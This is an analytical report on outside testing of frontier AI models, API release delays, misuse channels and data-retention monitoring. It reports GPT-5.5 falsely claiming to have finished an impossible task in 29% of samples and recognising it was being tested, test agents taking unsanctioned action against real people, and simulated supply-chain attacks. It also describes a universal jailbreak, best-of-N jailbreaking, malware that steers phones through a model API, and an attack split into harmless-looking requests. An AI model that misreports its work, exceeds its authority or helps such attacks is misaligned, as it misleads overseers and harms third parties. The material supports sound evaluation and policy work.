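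A tester who sees one failure learns little about how common failures are. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 25 failures, which means collecting about 25,000 answers if the model fails once in every 1,000. Collecting that many by hand would take almost five months of full-time work.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns, or one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy if no other safeguard caught them. An outsider would need about 5,300 turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, which would take 178 hours at about 30 turns an hour. The outsider would also need prompts that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, which only OpenAI has.

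Testers also need to repeat the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network ten times, and the model completed it once. At that rate, a tester who tried only once would have a 90% chance of seeing the model fail, and might conclude that it couldn't do the task.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. At its default reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 used 39 reasoning tokens and drew a slightly mangled bird. At the highest setting, it used 9,322 tokens, took almost four minutes and drew a much better one. If a tester compares two models without knowing each model's reasoning setting, the difference in results may come from the settings rather than the models.

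Willison prefers an API because a chat product's hidden system prompt can affect the results. The API reduces the influence of the company's instructions but doesn't eliminate it, since OpenAI's confirmation policy for GPT-5.5 applies there too.

The model also has to stay the same between tests. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in its GPT-5.5 card may differ from those it published at launch, because it tested the latest versions of those models. A chat user cannot go back to the launch version. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should keep access to a version even after it has been replaced, partly so that the developer can't publish only its best runs.

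Opening the API solves only part of the problem, because most people use the chat product, which includes a hidden prompt. A parent can't learn from an API test what ChatGPT will say to a teenager, so outsiders should test the product too. A few hundred questions typed into ChatGPT are too few to measure rare failures, so testers would need permission to run scripts against the product itself.

### Epoch AI's tests by hand

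Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, has shown how much testing is possible without an API. Its FrontierMath benchmark has 350 original mathematics problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate to early-career research level. The 50 hardest make up Tier 4, and the other 300 make up Tiers 1–3. All but 12 of the problems are secret.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a test that Google commissioned, though Epoch kept editorial control. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends far more computing on each question, and it was available in the Gemini app but not in an API. Four people entered all 350 problems into the app over several days. They saved each answer and a screenshot showing that Deep Think was on, and another evaluator checked the screenshot. When the app failed to respond, they retried up to ten times, but nine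 problems never got an answer.

Deep Think solved 29% of the secret problems in Tiers 1–3 and 10% of those in Tier 4, both records at the time. However, several things were out of Epoch's control:

- Epoch normally runs models in its own software, which gives them a tool for running Python code and a separate tool for submitting answers. Deep Think used the app's built-in code and search tools instead, so Epoch warned that the results weren't completely comparable with those of other models.
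- Deep Think gave 19 answers in the wrong format. Epoch went through them by hand and accepted nine as correct. Without those nine, the scores would have been about 26% and 8%.
- Epoch counted only one successful response per problem, so the scores don't show how much the model varies from one try to the next.

Accepting the nine answers was reasonable, because Epoch had chosen the format for its own convenience. But one of them accounted for one of the five Tier 4 problems that Deep Think solved, so a fifth of that score depended on a judgment call.

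In the same study, Epoch gave Deep Think two older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad ten times each, and the answers varied widely. The correct answer to one is 3, which Deep Think gave four times, always with completely wrong reasoning. It answered 2022 another four times. A single try could have made the model look right or badly wrong, and a score based only on final answers would have missed the faulty reasoning.

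Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared three such models through their web apps on the 48 secret Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six, Deep Think five, and Grok 4 Heavy fewer. The one-problem gap between the top two isn't statistically significant.

OpenAI opened an API for GPT-5 Pro at about the same time, so Epoch could rerun the same problems in its usual software. GPT-5 Pro again solved six, matching its score in the app. The two runs together solved eight different problems, so each must have solved two that the other missed. Because the second run used different software, the difference could come from the software, from chance or from both.

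API access doesn't always help. In January 2026, Epoch AI was testing GPT-5.2 Pro through the API, but its requests kept timing out, so it switched to ChatGPT and entered the problems by hand, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The model solved 15 of 48 problems (31%), beating the previous record of 19%.

That test also shows how an outsider with secret questions can run a check that the developer can't. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch kept back the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20, so there was no sign that it had done better on problems OpenAI had seen.

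Testing by hand becomes impractical when a model has to be run repeatedly. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI ran the model ten more times on Tier 4 and that it solved 38% of the problems at least once. In one of these runs, it solved a problem that no model had solved before. Ten runs of 48 problems is 480 attempts, well over the 350 manual attempts that took four people several days.

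Mathematics is also convenient to test by hand, because a short final answer is either right or wrong. Agents are much harder to test this way. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at its simulated networks, which nobody could do by copying and pasting, and found that the model was still improving as it approached that limit. And a tester who asked 350 safety questions and saw no failures could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 120.

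### What the terms allow

A script that types questions into ChatGPT would remove most of the labor, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. That presumably also rules out having an AI agent type the questions. On 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found OpenAI's text unchanged and Anthropic's 2025 version still posted. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

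Some manual testing breaks the rules too. Both companies forbid users to bypass protective measures, which is what people testing the safeguards try to do. They also forbid account sharing, so a team of four needs four accounts.

The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which can end a study halfway through, though OpenAI allows appeals. The legal risk is less certain but not trivial. OpenAI's arbitration clause still allows court orders to stop unauthorized use, and Anthropic requires users who break its terms to cover its losses, including lawyers' fees. A university's lawyers may well advise against a study for these reasons, even if no company wants to sue.

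Willison's plugin for GPT-5.5 uses a Codex subscription. Peter Steinberger of OpenAI called this use "officially supported", but only in a social media post, and the consumer terms still ban programmatic extraction. A company can also block this kind of access, as Anthropic did when it stopped OpenClaw, an agent program, from connecting to its subscriptions in much the same way.

An API contract usually allows customers to use scripts. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for instance, forbid customers to extract data "other than as permitted through the APIs". But a contract that allows scripts may still forbid testing. A June 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for business customers, since replaced, barred them from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" the service. Read literally, that would have barred a paying customer from running the FrontierMath benchmark.

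Companies need these rules to act against abuse, and scripts in a consumer app can overload it or copy the model. But the rules restrain people who read contracts much more than they restrain abusers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that since 25 December 2025, users of xAI's Grok had generated at least 20,000 images that broke its terms and that the European Commission had declared illegal. xAI had said it would suspend such users.

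A safe harbor would protect testers who act in good faith. The company would promise not to sue them or ban their accounts if they followed certain rules. Software companies often make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to AI safeguards. OpenAI already does something similar on a small scale. It launched a bounty program with GPT-5.5 in which selected researchers try to get past the model's biological safeguards and report what they find.

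It is hard to decide who would qualify as a tester, because a tester and an attacker may send identical prompts, and an attacker who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. Testers could register their accounts and describe their plans in advance, accept a limit on volume, and report serious flaws privately before publishing. Registration would make false claims harder, but it would also bring back the gatekeeping that open testing is supposed to avoid, unless someone other than the company decided who could register.

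A safe harbor would protect testers from lawsuits and bans, but it wouldn't give them an API. During a delay, that protection would help with large tests only if it also allowed testers to script the chat product.

### Outside testing of GPT-5.5

A company can reply that specialists have already tested the model by the time subscribers get it. GPT-5.5 is a good test of this argument because OpenAI described what several outside groups had received and what they found.

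OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a version of GPT-5.5 representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. CAISI and other US agencies studied whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios that matter for national security. CAISI found no broad increase in this ability over a version of GPT-5 trained to help without refusing. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's benchmarks, but experts who probed it directly saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

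AISI found a larger improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks when given five tries at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were wide, at 13 and 20 points. AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once inside. However, the simulated network used in the test had no active defenders, and the model failed another simulation involving an industrial control system.

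The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long attack scenarios. The model solved seven at least once, two more than GPT-5.4. Its average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 could substantially help novices and moderately skilled attackers, though it still saw weaknesses in areas such as operational security.

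Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior, tested a version representative of the final model. The model lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo found no deception in its other tests of covert behavior, and no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models. But in 22.1% of samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it might be in a test, which makes good behavior harder to interpret.

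This is serious work, and ordinary API access would not have allowed all of it. A version with fewer refusals shows what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing its training to refuse. CAISI's experts switched to that version whenever the launch version refused. These groups also worked early enough for OpenAI to act on their findings.

The testing was weakest on the final product. AISI found a way past the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them several times. But the version OpenAI gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says its final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity bypasses that outside experts had found in separate campaigns. That is useful evidence about known attacks, but it comes from OpenAI and doesn't replace the check AISI could not finish.

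SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The later version scored at or near the top on tests of expert knowledge and beat every human expert's score. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. The versions it tested also differed slightly from the one OpenAI released two weeks later, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

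Small differences between versions can matter. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the model.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues set out a common vocabulary for what companies give outside testers. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three access levels. The table also includes an ordinary API customer for comparison.

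| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API customer | The released model with its safeguards on | What the company publishes | None before release |
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers before release, the model's reasoning, versions with fewer refusals, and the ability to switch off filters | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
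| AL2, grey-box | Also further training on the tester's own data, and the probabilities the model assigns to each token | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also full access to the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They think AL1 is enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and that AL2 suits a release with a big jump in capability. They know of no company that has given outsiders as much access to a closed model as AL3 would.

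The 20-day minimum comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as appropriate for most tests. Companies have often given much less. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 was close to AL1 but lasted only six weekdays, less than a third of the minimum. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and tend to find only obvious problems.

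A company has reasons to give testers less access. Deep access could leak trade secrets, or safeguard details that would help attackers. Testers who work for several labs might carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising them takes staff time, and waiting for them can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the results no longer apply to the final version. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

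Their scheme also shows the limits of an open API. Safeguards on a released model can hide what it is able to do, and rate limits can keep samples too small. An API customer has less access than an AL1 tester in every respect except that the API serves the model people actually use. Testing what a model could do if its safeguards failed requires special access before release. An API is enough to measure how often the released model lies about finished work or gives bad medical advice.

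### Selected testers and open access

Testers that a company selects depend on it for their next invitation, which could discourage harsh findings. Nothing suggests this happened with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published Apollo's unflattering 29% result. Testers may also have to accept the company's claims unverified. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR, another evaluation group, tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. API customers need no invitation, but they aren't necessarily independent. For example, Google paid for one of Epoch's tests, and OpenAI funded Epoch's benchmark.

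Open access has a clearer advantage in breadth. The outside evaluations in the GPT-5.5 card covered cyberattacks, biology and deception, which are sensible priorities for a few specialists with little time. OpenAI itself evaluated the model's health answers and bias. Nearly 200 early partners also gave feedback on how they used the model, but this was not systematic testing. With an API, a hospital could run thousands of its own past questions, and a linguist could check whether the model refuses the same requests in Welsh. No company would think to invite all of these people, and most of them would not need a version with fewer refusals.

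Selected testers can finish before the public gets the model, but open testing can begin only at release, so its value depends on how long the API stays closed after that. For GPT-5.5 the delay was a day, which is hardly a loss to research. For deep research it was almost five months, long enough for many subscribers to come to rely on a tool that nobody outside the company could test at scale without breaking the terms of use. For GPT-5.2-Codex it was 27 days. That would barely affect a year-long academic study, but a group trying to find a new model's failures in its first weeks would miss the whole period.

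Some selected testers are freer to publish than others. AISI published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 within two weeks of the model's release. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra reached the API, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A government institute can evidently publish bad news about a company that gives it access. Private firms may have less freedom if they have signed confidentiality agreements. API customers can generally publish what they like, unless their contract restricts benchmarking.

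One good reason not to open every kind of test to everyone is that AI agents can act against people outside the test. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's own test agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing systems. It is a government institute with its own security engineers, so the same thing can happen to a hobbyist with an API key. The most dangerous agent tests probably belong with a few well-equipped groups, but the incident doesn't justify delaying tests of mathematics, honesty or medical advice.

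A company that worries about misuse at scale could open the API on launch day with a low daily limit on requests. If the limit were 3,000, any customer could finish the medical example in a day. Like an API delay, the limit would mainly hinder attacks that depend on volume. But it would be too low for AISI's longest agent tests.

Alternatively, the company could give testers API access before other customers. OpenAI gave GitHub early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and it could do the same for universities and nonprofit testers, with published criteria and a promise not to review their findings before publication.

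## Whether a delay prevents misuse

An API delay gives outside researchers less time to test a model and keeps businesses on an older one. It is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh these drawbacks. It won't prevent all the harm people would have done through the API, because some of them will find another way to do it and others will wait until the API is available.

The harm a delay averts is the harm people would have done by misusing the new model through the API during the delay, minus the harm those same people do anyway through the chat product, a coding agent, a different model, or the API once it opens.

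In an invented example, 100 criminals would each do $10,000 of damage through the API, or $1 million in all. The delay keeps all of them out of the API, but 60 use a coding agent instead and do just as much damage, 30 use an older model and do $8,000 each, and 10 give up. The delay therefore averts $160,000 of damage, or 16% of the total. It may even increase the damage some people do, because a criminal who switches to a model on a private server no longer has an account that the company can monitor and ban.

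Attackers can also use the company's previous model. Willison noted on GPT-5.5's launch day that GPT-5.4 would remain available, at half the API price planned for GPT-5.5. Delaying API access to GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't prevent attacks that GPT-5.4 could carry out equally well. But GPT-5.5 succeeded almost three times as often as GPT-5.4 on long attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, which suggests that some attacks did need the newer model.

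### Misuse through chat products and coding agents

The most useful count of misuse by channel comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Scores did not differ significantly between attackers who used only the chat product, only the API or only coding agents.

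The tasks people gave Claude were a better guide to risk. The 54 attackers who used it to move through a network after breaking in averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. One spying group, which Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, scored 100, the maximum. The spying group connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools, had it carry out many stages of an attack by itself, and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

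These findings are awkward for a policy of opening the coding agent first and the API later. They are weaker evidence than they look, though, for several reasons:

- Detected cases are not a sample of all cases. Anthropic included only accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail, and a coding agent's long record of commands probably makes that easier.
- Claude Code can run through an API as well as a subscription, so the 80% is not a count of subscribers.
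- Without knowing how many people use each channel, nobody can work out which has the higher rate of misuse.
- The API-only group may have been too small for a real difference to show up.
- The risk score doesn't measure total damage. Two attackers could score the same although one had a hundred times as many victims, and OpenAI's worry about the API is mainly about numbers.

The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), the people behind them used both ChatGPT and the API. In one operation, six accounts on X posted comments that matched a batch written with a single ChatGPT account. One person can produce that much text in a chat window in minutes, so withholding the API would hardly have slowed the operation.

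Many of these groups could also switch models easily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups OpenAI banned were increasingly using several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other models that make videos. A group that already uses several models loses little if one company holds back one model for three weeks.

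### Malware that calls an API

Some misuse does need an API. A malicious app on a stolen or infected phone has to query a model automatically, and an API is the obvious way to do that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PromptSpy, Android malware that sends the Gemini API a description of what is on the victim's screen. Gemini replies with the taps and swipes needed to reach the attacker's goal, and the malware performs them. Its operators can replace the API key remotely if Google blocks the old one. Google had earlier reported that another program, PromptFlux, used the same API to rewrite its own code and hide the new version.

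Delaying API access to Google's best model would not have stopped PromptSpy, because it uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Reading a phone screen doesn't take a frontier model, and malware authors have good reason to choose a fast, inexpensive one. A delay could matter for future malware that has to plan a difficult attack on the victim's machine, but these cases are not evidence that such malware exists.

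Google also saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked. This is much closer to the kind of misuse OpenAI fears from API access. However, Google did not say whether the group used an API or a chat app, and a few chat subscriptions would be enough to send thousands of prompts.

### Stolen keys and resold access

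The clearest evidence for the argument from scale comes from stolen API keys. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. No ordinary subscription would allow that much use. The victim's bill came to almost a million dollars. The thief was supplying a service that resold the access for about $60 a month.

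Stolen keys also weaken safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen API keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The attacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which gave people's political opinions. In another case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters crime group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

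During a delay, a thief cannot use a stolen API key to reach the new model, because the model isn't in the API. This is an advantage over opening the API with vetting alone, since a thief using a vetted customer's key looks like the customer.

However, a stolen key still works on the older models, and the protection ends the day the API opens. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reported that thieves had access to DeepSeek's R1 model the day after its release in January 2025. A delay therefore reduces this misuse in the long run only if the company uses the time to get better at catching stolen keys. The API safeguards that OpenAI described for GPT-5.5 are poorly suited to stolen keys. A thief can omit the end-user identifier or invent one, and a ban would apply to the victim's account, though the monitor would still check the answers.

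Thieves can also resell stolen subscriptions, which still give buyers access to a model while its API is delayed. In September 2026 Google reported that demand for stolen Gemini, Claude and coding-tool accounts had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled that year, according to SecurityBrief US. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) covered research by the security company Okta on two resale services, with 881 and nearly 970 users. The larger one claimed to offer "GPT Codex 5.5" through its own API. Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting, because such services sometimes substitute a cheaper one.

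The trade goes well beyond these two services. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reported that decoy systems set up by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI services between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar linked the campaign to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers. The figure counts attack sessions rather than successful thefts, so it is better evidence of demand than of damage.

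Some criminals want the newest models. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This is some support for withholding a dangerous model altogether. It doesn't show that withholding only the API would work, because the group would presumably have settled for a Claude subscription if one had included the model.

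Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of its newest models, with no API delay but with strict blocks on cybersecurity. In the cyber cases that Anthropic investigated up to August, it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, though it found one case of distillation. The attackers had all used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This suggests that strict blocking may be a substitute for a delay. But Fable had been out for less than three months and was offline for part of that time, and Anthropic's findings cover only the misuse it detected.

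### Programmatic use of GPT-5.5 through Codex

During the one-day wait, Willison's plugin let subscribers use GPT-5.5 in their own programs. It supported images, ongoing conversations and tool use, which covers most of what an API does for one person's work. Willison had built it by asking Claude Code to study Codex's published source code, so it did not require much specialist effort.

OpenAI already knew about this route. On 30 March, more than three weeks before the launch, Romain Huet of OpenAI publicly encouraged people to use their subscriptions in other companies' tools, even Claude Code. OpenAI could therefore reasonably object to unlimited use of GPT-5.5 by API customers, but not to automation as such.

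Plan limits, monitoring, account bans and trained refusals still applied to subscribers who automated their requests. But attackers pool accounts to get around the limits. Google found that a China-linked group was pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and that another had tried to use software that automatically signs up for premium accounts and then cancels them. Attackers would still need a very large pool to match the 500,000 calls made with stolen keys, so the limits probably deter the heaviest use.

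Delaying API access would not stop someone with a working jailbreak. According to OpenAI, the universal jailbreak that AISI found before GPT-5.5's release took six hours of expert work and succeeded on every malicious cyber request in the test, including in long agent tasks. If an attacker had found a similar jailbreak that still worked after launch, they could have used it through a Codex subscription, without API access.

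### Rival and open-weight models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were pairing agent software designed for security testing with cheap, capable open models or with illegal resellers of API access, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attacks broke into some organizations' systems and disrupted their work. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explained that the attackers were quickly finding simple weaknesses that organizations had neglected for years, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than exploiting new vulnerabilities.

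Delaying API access to a frontier model would probably have prevented very few of these attacks. Trying weak passwords on thousands of systems takes persistence, and an older model can do it just as well. The illegal resellers are a partial exception, since some of them depend on stolen API keys, but nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that the attackers needed the latest model.

Skilled criminals have another reason to prefer open models, which is that no AI company monitors a model they run on a rented server. The security company Bitsight studied 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Some forum members also remove the models' trained refusals. Forum mentions are only a rough guide to what people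 do, but SiliconANGLE reported that a suspected China-linked group ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from the monitors on commercial APIs.

How well an open model can substitute for a closed one depends on the task. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable on cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open models might take longer to match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Lawfare cited a test of another Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, about two months after the release of Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

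This lag gives some support for delaying API access. The three delays that OpenAI attributed to safety each lasted 27 days or less, so open models had no time to catch up before the API opened. An attacker who needed the newest model's ability to find unknown flaws could not get it by downloading an open model. But a delay cannot prevent attacks that a five-month-old model can carry out, because those are already possible without any company's permission.

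### Which misuse a delay could reduce

A delay is most likely to reduce attacks that need both the newest model and more requests than a pool of subscriptions can supply, such as searching thousands of software packages for unknown flaws. It also keeps the new model from people using stolen API keys and from the end users of other companies' products. Someone who wants to misuse the model through another company's coding assistant has to get a subscription instead, and some won't bother.

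Delaying API access is unlikely to do much about scams, influence operations or break-ins that a person guides by hand with a coding agent. It would not stop malware that runs on a small model, or mass attacks on weak passwords. These make up most of the cases that the companies and the NCSC describe. The reported cases are partly those that are easiest to detect, so large automated searches for flaws may be more common than the reports suggest.

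A delay may only postpone much of the harm it prevents at first. An attacker can wait 19 days for the API and then carry out the same attack, unless defenders have used that time to fix the flaw or the finished safeguards block the attack. Three or four weeks is enough time to patch some software, but a single day is rarely enough to write a patch and get people to install it. OpenAI's Codex-first release order helps because defenders can start looking for flaws immediately, though attackers with a subscription can too.

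Keeping people out for one day therefore probably prevented almost no harm from GPT-5.5, though the delay may have affected the quality of the safeguards. The delays of 19 and 27 days may have prevented some harm. For GPT-5.2-Codex the amount was probably small, since developers already had GPT-5.2, which was about as good at hacking exercises. The delay for GPT-5.3-Codex is the most likely to have mattered, because that model was clearly better at the exercises and defenders had time to act.

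### What companies would have to publish

The opening of an API is a natural experiment that can test whether the delay prevented misuse. When OpenAI opened the API for GPT-5.3-Codex on 24 February 2026, people who wanted to misuse the model got a second channel. If confirmed misuse in Codex then stayed level while API cases rose, the API added misuse that the delay had been preventing. If Codex cases fell by as much as API cases rose, people had only moved from Codex to the API. OpenAI has the records to check this but has not published such a comparison.

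To make the comparison, a company would have to publish, for each model and each week around its release:

- the number of confirmed misuse cases in each channel, alongside the number of active accounts;
- how many cases used more requests than one subscription allows;
- how many involved stolen keys or accounts;
- how severe the cases were, on one scale for all channels.

The company would also need to know how well its monitors catch misuse in chat and in the API, because a rise in cases might only mean that the API's monitor catches a larger share. It could measure this by having trusted testers send the same harmful requests through both and counting how many are caught. Attackers would learn very little from these totals. One release would not show whether a delay prevents misuse, because the number of users changes quickly after a launch, but a few releases with different delays might.

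A company cannot see which users leave for a rival's model or an open one. If OpenAI blocks an attacker who then does the same damage with Claude or GLM, OpenAI records a success. To measure how often this happens, companies would have to share information about banned users, which raises privacy problems, or a public body such as the NCSC would have to record which models attackers used in the incidents it investigates.

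## Whether API use can be monitored without storing customers' data

An AI company can detect and count some kinds of API misuse only if it keeps a record of many requests. But many businesses use the API under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term that stops the company from storing their requests or the model's answers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on whether they could safely offer ZDR with their strongest models.

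### An attack in harmless pieces

Suppose one account sends a model these requests over two weeks, each in a separate conversation:

- Which version of this file-transfer program fixed the login bug?
- Write a script that lists the program's version on each of these 300 servers.
- How do companies usually set up remote access for their technicians?
- Which events does this security product record by default?
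- Compress this large folder and copy it out overnight so that it doesn't slow the network.

A system administrator might ask any of these for routine work. Together they could also be the steps of a data theft: find the servers that still have the flaw, get in, avoid notice and take the files. A monitor that checks one request at a time and keeps nothing would probably let all five through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

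Detecting other kinds of misuse also requires a longer record. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says stolen keys are hard to detect unless the company can monitor traffic for abnormal behavior.

A longer record doesn't make detection reliable, because honest administrators send those five requests too. Suppose attackers hold 10 of 100,000 accounts, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest accounts. It flags about 109 accounts, about 100 of them honest. Someone has to either read what those accounts sent or trust the monitor, and customers care a great deal about who reads it.

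### Whose requests companies store

OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention (ZDR) on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro chat plans, and the research firm Forrester noted that Anthropic's consumer subscriptions already included a retention period. When people try a new model in a chat app, the company therefore normally keeps a record that it can search for a time.

Most API customers also leave a record, because OpenAI by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs can include prompts and answers. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR) or for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all content out of the logs but leaves every feature available. Banks and hospitals apply for these, but so do other customers. For example, a customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada, Japan or Australia must first get one of the two.

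A model can therefore be harder to monitor in the API than in chat, but mainly when approved customers use it. OpenAI has already reviewed those customers, while it keeps the usual 30-day logs on a stranger who opens an account to misuse the API. Zero data retention is a reason to delay access for some large customers, but a poor reason to delay it for every developer.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

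When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. Instead, it would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. According to Forrester, the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements and allowed no opt-out. Customers with such agreements could keep using older Claude models under the old terms.

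Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything except safety, and to log every time a person looked at it. It would delete almost everything after 30 days. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years and let approved reviewers read it.

The article reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had warned of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's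 *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI agreed that it needed to look across requests but thought it could do so without giving up ZDR. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which was designed to work like this:

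1. OpenAI's existing automated checks examine each request on its own, as before.
2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own servers, with the text encrypted under the customer's keys.
3. OpenAI's software goes back over related requests and looks for patterns.
4. If it finds one, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity.
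5. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to send OpenAI the text, for example to appeal.

The one exception under ZDR is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

The signal could carry very little private information. If it had, for example, 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible alerts, and each would convey less than seven bits, about as much as a single typed character.

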